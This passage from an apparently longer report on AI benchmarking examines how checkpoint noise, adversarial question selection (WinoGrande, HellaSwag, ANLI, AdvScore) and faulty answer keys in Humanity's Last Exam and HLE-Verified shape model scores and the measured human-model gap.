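For models above 1 billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio but could not check the rankings. They compared models that different developers had trained with similar amounts of computing power. From 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the ratio fell from 39.8 to 8.2 on HellaSwag and from 8.7 to 2.0 on SocialIQA, a test about social situations. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 2.3 to 10.2. A developer who chose tests by their ratios on small models would have preferred HellaSwag to Minerva MATH, although Minerva MATH had the higher ratio for the largest models.

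Frontier models also go through a lot of further training after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. In *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI tested 23 checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after a short round of fine-tuning on worked examples. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for the ten later ones. One checkpoint ranked sixth before fine-tuning and first after it.

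Some of that disagreement may be noise, because the ten later checkpoints were within 1.3 points of each other before fine-tuning, the developers fine-tuned each one only once, and they used different benchmarks before and after. The trend late in training is harder to explain as noise, since scores before fine-tuning stayed near 65 while scores after it rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Anyone who looked only at the scores before fine-tuning would have concluded that the model had stopped improving.

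How well early scores predict later ones depends on the test. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between HellaSwag scores before and after fine-tuning. For WinoGrande, another common-sense test, the correlation was −0.31 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.32 for models with 1 billion. Early scores can also help predict results after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that checkpoints more likely to solve a problem within several attempts generally did better after this training.

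Probability scores have a similar limit at the frontier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text and is closely related to bits per byte. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss, another way to express perplexity, does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

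The controlled experiment with the 25 text collections used models of the same design and size. Even in such experiments, the choice of training settings can affect which collection looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two versions of a text collection. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, reversed which version looked better. With a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 collections based on small models was nearly the same as the ranking based on larger models whose settings the researchers had tuned for each collection. Rival frontier models differ in data, design, size and settings all at once, so we can't tell from a higher score which of these made the difference.

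Fluid Benchmarking has a different problem with frontier models. It gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 earlier models could answer. A new model stronger than all 102 soon reaches these questions, and the method can't tell which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with new models' answers. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that giving models different questions also makes direct comparison harder. Two rival models may have few questions in common, so it is difficult to count those on which they disagree.

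Checkpoint noise matters less to a buyer choosing between finished models than to a developer choosing training data. The developer wants to know whether the same data would produce the better model again in another training run, while the buyer gets one particular checkpoint and benefits if it happens to be a good one. The exception is a test like BoolQ, where a checkpoint may score well because it leans towards the more common answer at that point in training, which doesn't help the buyer.

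## Experiments on question selection: how choosing questions that models fail creates a gap

Fluid Benchmarking picks questions that suit a model's ability. Many test makers have instead picked questions because a particular model gets them wrong. Researchers call this adversarial selection and the model the adversary. Adversarial selection gives a test more headroom, but it also creates part of the gap between models and people, because any model will score badly on a test made of questions it got wrong.

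Test makers have two ways to select questions that models fail. They can use a model to filter a finished pool of questions, or have people write questions until a model fails.

### Filtering a finished pool

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used a filter called AFLite to build a test of common sense. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two possible answers. Crowdworkers wrote the items in pairs that are nearly identical but have opposite answers. In one item, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The paired item replaces "less" with "more", which changes the answer from Robert to Samuel.

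The workers wrote 77,000 items, and about 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. The filter then worked as follows:

1. The researchers used 6,000 of the items to train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and then discarded those items.
2. They used this model to turn each of the other 47,000 items into a list of numbers that represents its text.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 items, and had each one predict the answers to the items it had not seen.
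4. They scored each item by the share of these predictions that were right.
5. They removed the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 75%.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 items qualified for removal.

This left 12,282 items, about a quarter of the pool.

The reasoning is that such simple classifiers can't work out who had less time before school, so an item they get right probably contains an accidental clue. One item the filter removed is about a monkey that loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them exciting. "Loves" and "exciting" are both positive words, so a classifier can pick the balls by matching tone. But some items may be predictable simply because they are easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), who tested AFLite on other datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, acknowledge that it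 can remove these items too.

People scored 94.0% on the finished test, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, and BERT scored 64.9%. RoBERTa did better than BERT even though the filter used RoBERTa's representation of the items. One likely reason is that the final RoBERTa trained on about 41,000 items, most of which the filter had rejected for the test. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training items, it did no better than guessing.

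### Replacing wrong answers

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea to the wrong answers instead of to whole questions. Each description has four possible endings. One is the real continuation, from a video caption or a how-to article, and a language model wrote the other three.

On SWAG, an earlier version of the test, BERT had scored almost 87%, close to the human score of 88%. But it still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, so it had largely learned to recognise machine-written text. For HellaSwag, the researchers used a better language model to write the endings and BERT to filter them. They trained BERT on part of the data to spot the real ending, replaced the machine-written endings in the rest that it easily rejected, and repeated this with a new split each time.

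After this, BERT scored 25.5% on the video items, about the same as guessing. But people scored only 60%, because some of the remaining wrong endings sounded realistic. The researchers therefore asked workers to rate the endings, replaced the machine-written ones that seemed realistic, and kept the items on which workers agreed most. People's score rose to 94.0% and BERT's to 51.7%.

At launch, people scored 95.6% overall and BERT scored 47.3%. This gap came from selecting questions twice, once for endings that fooled BERT and once for items that people found clear. In the 2021 comparison by Vania and colleagues, RoBERTa-Large had already closed about three quarters of the gap.

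### Writing questions until a model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write test items meant to fool a model. The test, ANLI, has the same task as SNLI but uses longer passages. A writer receives a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely correct", and tries to write a statement that fits the answer but that the model gets wrong. After each attempt, the writer sees the model's prediction and can try again, up to 5 times in the first round of the project and 10 times in later rounds.

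In one item, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered that the statement was neither correct nor incorrect.

At least two other people checked each statement that fooled the model, and the test contains only the failures they confirmed. The researchers then trained a stronger model with the new data and started another round. The adversary was BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third.

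By the error rates that Nie and colleagues report, the checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent model failures in the first round and 49% in each of the other two. Without this checking, about half of the test items in those two rounds would have had answers that other people did not support. A language expert who later examined 500 confirmed items from each round found only 3 to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

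However, checking can't remove the adversary's disadvantage. BERT, the adversary in the first round, scored 0% on that round's test by design, while a RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6%. On MultiNLI the same two models scored 86.7% and 90.8%, so selection widened the gap from 4 points to 48. On the third round's test, where RoBERTa models were the adversaries, BERT scored 28.8% and RoBERTa 22.1%. Both scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so BERT's lead doesn't show which model is better at the task.

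*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdversarialQA, which uses the same approach for questions about a passage. The test has three sets of questions, each written to make a different model fail.

### A worked example

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 questions, 50 of which are miskeyed, meaning the answer key lists a wrong answer. Model A answers 90% of the other 950 correctly and is marked wrong on 45 of the miskeyed ones, so it scores 86% on the whole pool.

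A test maker now keeps only the items that model A failed, so A scores 0% on the new test. Of the 140 items kept, 95 are sound and 45 are miskeyed. The share of miskeyed items has risen from 5% to 32%, because a model that usually knows the right answer will usually disagree with a wrong key.

Model B is exactly as good as A, but its errors are unrelated to A's. It answers about 86 of the 95 sound items correctly and matches the wrong key by chance on 4 or 5 of the 45 miskeyed items, so it scores about 64%. A person who knows every true answer scores 68%, because they lose all 45 miskeyed items. On the original pool, this person scored 95% and both models were 9 points behind. On the selected test, A is 68 points behind and B only about 4.

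If checkers remove the miskeyed items, the person scores 100%, B scores 90% and A still scores 0%. A's gap to the human score therefore grows to 100 points, even though A gets 90% of the correctly keyed items in the original pool right.

Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes. With the overlap Wang found typical, B would get only about 60 of the 140 items right, or 43%. The more the two models' errors overlap, the closer B's score comes to A's, and the harder the test seems for models in general.

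If Model A's errors were partly random, it would also score above zero when it took the test again. Suppose it always fails 50 of the sound items and has an even chance of passing each of another 90. On the first run it would fail about 45 of those 90, which gives the 95 failures on sound items. On a second run, it would pass about half of these 45 and score about 16% without having improved.

This effect could be large for today's agents. In the AgentLens runs, one model failed one test point every time and passed 16 others in some runs but not all. If it passed each of those 16 half the time, keeping only the points it failed in one run would leave about nine, and the model would pass about four of them on the next run.

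ANLI has a similar pattern. The RoBERTa adversaries scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the tests from their own rounds. In those rounds, writers tried to fool one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random for each attempt. The models differed only in their random starting values, but one could still correctly answer an item that had fooled another. Their scores were nonetheless well below chance, so all the models shared most of the weaknesses the writers found.

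### How the choice of adversary changes the human gap

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI with three adversaries. The table shows the accuracy of three models and of people on each version, and the gap between people and the best model, RoBERTa.

| Adversary | ESIM+ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | People | Score spread | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 88.1 | 3.9 | −4.5 |
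| ESIM+GloVe | 61.5 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| BERT | 54.2 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 8.9 |
| RoBERTa | 51.9 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 77.8 | 10.7 | 15.2 |

RoBERTa goes from 4.5 points above the human score to 15.2 points below it, mostly because of which items the test makers kept. A small part of the fall comes from the models having less training data on each filtered version. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on ordinary SNLI after training on a random sample about the same size as its own filtered set.

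Filtering also made the test better at separating these models. The spread rose from 3.9 points to more than 17 with the two weaker adversaries, and the order of the models stayed the same. Using RoBERTa as the adversary produced the largest human gap but a smaller spread, so a weaker adversary would have been the better choice for comparing these three models.

Le Bras and colleagues argue that the lower scores are more accurate because ordinary SNLI contains many accidental clues. A RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not compare the two, still scored 72.0% on the original but 48.5% on the version filtered with RoBERTa. Models trained on filtered data also did better on HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that rely on shared words and phrases.

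This is good evidence that 92.6% overstates how well RoBERTa understood the sentences, but it doesn't show that 62.6% is the right figure. People also scored 10 points lower on the items that remained, which suggests that the filter kept a larger share of items with disputed answers and removed some that were simply easy.

### Eighteen models on filtered tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a much larger experiment with 18 models and four datasets: MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each model in turn as the adversary and tested all 18 on the resulting set. They filtered only the test items and left the training data unchanged, so a fall in scores had to come from the selection. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering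 runs.

Filtering with stronger adversary models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored more than 45% after the researchers filtered it with the strongest adversary. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less and mostly stayed far above chance.

The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. On MultiNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries heavily distorted the ranking. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the order was not consistent.

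Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the rankings may be noisy simply because the remaining items are hard. If most models are close to guessing on most of the items, much of the order is due to chance. On the hardest versions of MultiNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45%, so neighbouring models were about 0.6 points apart on average. On such a test with 1,000 items, the standard error of a single score would be about 1.5 points. The original ranking was also uncertain, since seven of the models had scored between 89.1 and 90.8% on the full MultiNLI test.

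When the researchers filtered a test with a model and then tested a fully trained version of the same model on it, that version's rank fell by several places in almost every case and never rose. Noise can't easily explain this result. It tends to lower the ranks of the top models and raise those of the bottom ones, but it should move models in the middle both ways. The selection therefore seems to particularly disadvantage the model used for filtering. A benchmark that one company's model helped to filter could put that company's later models at a disadvantage if they share its weaknesses.

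The size of this disadvantage depends on the method. BERT was still the best model on HellaSwag, and RoBERTa was still the best on the version of SNLI it had helped to filter, but both were well ahead of the few other models compared. Among 18 models, many with similar scores, a modest disadvantage is enough to lower a model's rank by several places.

Stronger adversaries also left items on which people agreed less. In MultiNLI and SNLI, the original annotators had very often agreed on the items that the filter removed in its first pass. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict how people's answers split, instead of counting only the majority answer as right.

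The same study tested models on ANLI and AdversarialQA. All the models did worse on these than on ordinary tests, but stronger ones still tended to do better. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the two ANLI rounds that used it as the adversary. This fits the filtering results, but only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for these datasets.

### Questions that are hard only for models

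A gap created by choosing questions that models fail can still reflect a real difference between models and people. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues asked quiz enthusiasts to write questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. The writers could see a model's guesses and which words had led to them.

In one example, a writer sets a question whose answer is Brahms and includes the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The model answers correctly. When the writer changes the title to the original German, the model no longer answers correctly. A person who knows the piece would probably recognise it in either language.

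Wallace and colleagues then read 60 of these questions and 60 ordinary ones to experienced players, who showed no sign of finding the adversarial questions harder. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones, and that difference was statistically significant.

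Models, including ones the question writers had never seen, did much worse on the adversarial questions. One such model's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on questions written to defeat a search-based system. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost to a comparable team 300 to 30 on the adversarial ones. A faulty answer key and errors peculiar to one model, the main problems in the worked example, can't explain these results well.

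The questions aimed at a neural network were less convincing because they fooled neural models but had little effect on the search-based system. Checking that people can answer a question is therefore not enough to show that it exposes a weakness of models in general. Test makers also need to try it on models that were not used to select it.

### AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned these checks into a number called AdvScore. They collect answers from people and models and fit a single IRT model without guessing to all of them. For each item they calculate:

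m = chance that skilled people pass − chance that skilled models pass

AdvScore = m/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Skilled people and skilled models are those with above-average ability in their own group. The discount δ measures how much the chances of passing differ among the most expert people. The bonus κ is larger for items that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones. It depends only on item discrimination, α, because its formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−α).

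Suppose skilled people have an 80% chance of passing an item and skilled models have a 50% chance, so m is 0.30. If δ is 0.1 and α is 2, κ is 0.86 and the AdvScore is about 0.51. An item that models pass more often than people gets a negative score. A miskeyed item that both groups fail gets a score near zero, as would the 45 miskeyed items in the worked example.

The discount for disagreement is fairly weak. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average distance from the mean can't exceed 0.5, and δ can't reduce the score by more than a third. For crowdworkers, Sung and colleagues also calculate δ from the probabilities the IRT model predicts, not directly from people's answers. These probabilities differ only because the experts' estimated abilities differ, so δ could miss a real dispute over the answer.

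Sung and colleagues used ten models to score four datasets. Their own AdvQA had the highest average score, at 0.31, followed by the Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues at 0.13. FM2, a fact-checking test, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of general knowledge questions, scored −0.21. AdvQA had some advantages because its writers worked against newer models than the Quizbowl writers had, and because editors and expert players removed more than half of its original 399 questions.

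The Quizbowl questions had the highest AdvScore with the models of 2020, but their score fell sharply over the next four years. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. Selection can therefore expose a real weakness that later models no longer have, so a human gap measured at launch may not apply to them. With tools, the best model now answers most of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, although its makers also kept questions that leading models had failed.

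### The dispute over adversarial selection

Bowman and Dahl argue that finding questions that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Any imperfect model would fail a test that consisted entirely of its own errors. Selection also removes questions that test skills the model used for selection has already mastered, so the test may not show when a new model lacks one of those skills.

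Bowman and Dahl also object that selection rewards models for being different instead of better. Suppose two more models take the 140-item test from the worked example. Model C answers 80% of sound items correctly, and its errors are unrelated to A's. Model D is a copy of A with 20 of its errors on sound items corrected, so it answers 92% of them correctly. C scores about 58% on the test and D scores 14%, even though D is a much better model. Bowman and Dahl warn that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data that the adversary trained on.

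They would prefer ordinary tests with harder questions, better checking and more items. But detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that a simple inference test with 500,000 items and ten labels per item would cost more than $1 million. Adversarial selection is attractive partly because it produces difficult items without such a large test.

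Defenders of the method reply that the adversary should keep changing. Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a website where people write questions against the best current models over several rounds. Nie and colleagues suggest using a varied group of models as the adversary and collecting a new round of questions whenever the test saturates. Zellers and colleagues go further, saying that a task is solved only when nobody can build another version that defeats the latest models. They add that fixed tests are biased too, because models can score well on them by learning accidental clues.

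Changing the adversary between rounds reduces the disadvantage to any one model, but it doesn't restore the easy items, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) proposes reporting a model's accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. Suppose 80% of the original items are easy and 20% are hard, and a model scores 95% on the easy ones and 40% on the hard ones. Its overall score is 84%. If an adversarial version has 40% easy items and 60% hard ones, the same model scores 62%. Anyone who knows the original mix can recover the 84% from the two separate scores.

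Mehrbakhsh and colleagues showed that this works on three sets of images, using the failure rate of many earlier models on each image as the measure of its difficulty. It works only if the hard items are a fair sample of those in the original pool. A test made from one model's failures doesn't meet that condition, and neither does one with newly written trick questions.

The two sides disagree less about another use of adversarial questions. Bowman and Dahl support competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each of several models. These competitions count the attempts a model passes as well as those it fails, so no model starts at zero.

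Nie and colleagues report that, on Wikipedia passages, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed failure fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 7.4. The models became harder to fool, but the writers' limit on tries and their pay also changed between rounds. A fair comparison of two models would need the same writers to attack both with the same passages, pay and limit on tries.

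## Audits of answer keys: how much of the shortfall is error in the test

Selecting questions that AI models get wrong tends to collect questions whose answer keys are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a well-studied case. Its makers estimate that experts dispute about 15% of its answers, and an outside audit found fault with about 29% of its chemistry and biology questions. Errors on that scale limit how high any model or person can score.

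### The highest score a faulty key allows

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's items is miskeyed. A model gets a share a of the correctly keyed items right, and on a share m of the miskeyed items it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its expected score is:

score = (1 − e)a + em

A person who knows every true answer gets every correctly keyed item right (a = 1) and never matches a wrong key (m = 0), so they score 1 − e, where e is the share of items that are miskeyed. If 15% of the items are miskeyed, that person scores 85%. A model that gets 90% of the correctly keyed items right and never matches a wrong key scores 76.5%. Of its 23.5-point shortfall from 100%, 15 points come from errors in the key and 8.5 from its own mistakes.

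A question with two defensible answers lowers the score ceiling less than a miskeyed one does, because a well-informed person will sometimes pick the listed answer. If they pick it half the time and such questions make up 10% of the test, the ceiling falls by 5 points.

Errors in the answer key make the measured gap between models and humans slightly too small if people took the same test, because the errors lowered their scores too. If researchers instead assumed that experts would score 100%, the errors make the gap too large.

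When models score near the maximum, errors in the answer key can reverse their ranking. For example, if 10% of the items are miskeyed, a model that answers 98% of the other items correctly and never matches a wrong key scores 88.2%. A model that answers only 96% of the other items correctly but matches 30% of the wrong keys scores 89.4%. The second model may match wrong keys because they were in its training data or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions.

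### How questions got into Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the exam made by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors. Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About 41% of the finished exam is mathematics, and about three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer rather than multiple choice.

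Each question went through these steps:

1. The submission system gave the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and two more OpenAI models tried it if it had no image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could have one model answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.
2. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this check and went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the field.
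3. One to three reviewers suggested improvements to each question, which left about 6,000 candidates.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection of 2,500 public questions, plus a private set for detecting models that had trained on the public ones.

The reviewers checked whether a question followed the guidelines, but the makers did not expect them to verify the whole solution, so accuracy depended mainly on the contributor's own answer. Even a low error rate among the attempts could have led to a much higher one among the questions that went to review. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models' answers failed to match nearly all of those keys, these questions would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that went to review.

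The first scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. The makers call these low scores "partially by design", since they had used all four models to screen out questions the models could answer. They attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Selection against these particular models is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek R1 was not one of the screening models, but it still scored just 8.5% on the questions without images.

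### Why estimates of the error rate differ

To audit the exam before release, its makers had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. They then discussed each suspected error with the students and the question's author until they agreed. They used the results to find and fix similar problems elsewhere, and repeated the audit on another 200 questions. This produced an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set.

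In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published a much higher figure for chemistry and biology. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the exam's answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers then arranged their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%.

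| Audit | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers, before release | 200 from the whole exam | Disagreement that remained after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Answer incorrect or misleading according to published research | About 29% |
| The makers, after FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after review by several experts | About 18% |
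| The same review, counted differently | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagreed | 25% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | Answer wrong or physically impossible | 16% |

The makers' last two figures come from the same review, which gives 18% or 25% depending on whether one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. This difference in counting rules accounts for more than half of the gap between the makers' and FutureHouse's estimates.

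There are good arguments for the stricter rule. The makers describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, so a literature search may not support a correct answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer looking for the best possible answer can wrongly reject the key. But letting authors defend their questions could also save some bad ones, particularly where the only evidence is unpublished.

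The physics result comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of reasoning errors that needed reliable questions. Its researchers kept only text questions that had exact answers and required several steps of physical reasoning. They closely reviewed the remaining 99 and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or unphysical. They also dropped 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions, some because the problem was self-contradictory or physically impossible.

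Chance alone could explain the differences between the lower estimates. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on 15.4% is about 5 points, and with 99 questions, the margin on 16% is about 7. These estimates can't show whether physics questions have a higher error rate than the exam as a whole.

The makers say that 15.4% is in line with other well-known benchmarks, including SNLI. But SNLI's 11% is the rate at which single workers disagreed with the majority vote. The disagreements in the exam's audit are more serious because they remained after organisers, authors and auditors had discussed them. MMLU is a closer comparison. In the audit data that Heineman and colleagues used, 20 of its 57 subjects had errors in at least 5% of their questions, so most subjects were below that level.

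### HLE-Verified: repairing the exam

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions and tried to repair the faulty ones. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several strong models also attempted each question up to eight times, to flag cases where they consistently disagreed with the key. The project's own experts then decided which questions to accept unchanged. For the faulty ones, two independent teams and some models proposed corrections, and the project's experts chose a final version.

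The result has three parts:

- 668 questions passed without changes.
- 1,143 questions passed after revision.
- 689 questions remain uncertain, because the experts disagreed or could not establish the answer.

The 73% of the exam covered by these counts includes questions whose answers were correct. Many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, and an uncertain question may be sound. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass at first, the experts found about 60% of the answers valid.

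One clear error was in a question about a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, and the revised key places it in the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

Another correction, to a question about speculative decoding, is more debatable. In this technique, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of proposals the target accepts if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because different computations on the hardware produce small numerical differences. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but the original may better describe what happens in practice.

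Zhai and colleagues tested the models on the text-only questions before and after revision, averaging five attempts per question. The "revised items" in the table are those whose question or final answer changed. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy, revised items | Calibration error, revised items |
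|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
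| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the revised items and by 8 to 12 points on the full set. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on revised items gives the approximate share of questions that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the revised items and 9.95 points overall, so the revised items must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The result is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. This share is well above the exam makers' figure of 15.4%, partly because it includes questions revised for unclear wording or faulty notation as well as those with wrong answers.

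Calibration is better with fewer wrong keys because a model that gives the right answer with 90% confidence is scored as badly overconfident when the key is wrong. But wrong keys can't explain most of the first models' calibration error. GPT-4o got only 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89, so it was usually confident in its wrong answers to sound questions too.

Every model scored higher on the repaired questions than on the rest of the exam. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions but only about 24% on the others, judging by its overall results. Many of the repaired questions were probably fairly easy and had passed the original screening only because a fault made the models fail.

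The measured gain may still be too large. Models helped flag suspicious questions and propose corrections, so the reviewers were more likely to find errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them. Experts made the final decisions, but a persuasive wrong answer from a model could have influenced some of those decisions.

### Correction changes the level more than the ranking

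On the full set, correction leaves the seven models in the same order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moves slightly ahead of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with which it had been tied. The gap between the best and worst models narrows only from 20.5 points to 19.2. A buyer choosing among these models would have reached much the same conclusion from the original exam, but would have underestimated all of them.

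The ranking changes more on the revised items, where GPT-5.2 moves from third to first and Gemini 3 Pro from second to third. The new ranking is uncertain because there are only about 560 revised items. GPT-5.2's final lead of 3.5 points over Gemini 3 Pro is little more than one standard error if the models' mistakes are unrelated. But GPT-5.2 gained 8 points more from the corrections than Gemini 3 Pro did, which is harder to explain by chance.

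Correcting these items also narrowed the spread of the models' scores on them from 12.2 points to 9.4, even though accuracy moved closer to 50%, where a good item is most informative. The spread on the faulty version may have been wider partly because models differed in how well they guessed what the question's author meant or matched the author's mistake, and such differences are of little use for comparing knowledge.

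The newest published score on the corrected exam is 54.9%, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. That is 6.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score in the original HLE-Verified tests, although the two tests may have allowed different tools or included different questions. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes the model's gains partly to extra reasoning steps and repeated use of tools. One score can't show how well the corrected exam separates current models, and Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4 includes neither version of the exam.

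### How much of the rise in scores is ability

Scores on the original exam have risen from 8.0% for o1 to 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Corrections to the answer key can't explain much of this rise, because the public questions and their errors stayed largely the same.

If 15.4% of the questions are miskeyed, reproducing wrong answers can't explain most of Claude Fable 5.2's gain over o1. Even if Claude Fable 5.2 matched every wrong key, it would still need 58.8 points from sound questions, so it must have got at least 69% of them right. o1 got at most about 9% of the sound questions right, even if it earned all its points on them. The improvement on sound questions is therefore at least 60 percentage points.

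Some of that improvement may come from tools or exposure to the questions. Training data for models built after the launch could include the public questions and answers, so the *Nature* paper lists these models separately. The makers removed questions that models with search tools could easily look up, but later models search better and may find pages that discuss the exam itself.

HLE-Verified gives some evidence against memorisation as the main cause. A model that had memorised the original key should score well on miskeyed items when graded against the old answers and badly when graded against the corrected ones. All seven models did the opposite, scoring 8 to 20% before revision and 43 to 52% afterwards. The evidence is weaker because some revisions changed the question as well as the answer, and it does not cover models released after early 2026.

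Errors in the answer key have come to account for a larger share of the shortfall as scores have risen. When o1 scored 8%, a 15.4% error rate could account for at most a sixth of the 92 points it lost. Claude Fable 5.2 is 25.8 points short of a perfect score. If it never matches a wrong key, errors in the test account for about 60% of that shortfall, and it correctly answers about 88% of the questions without errors.

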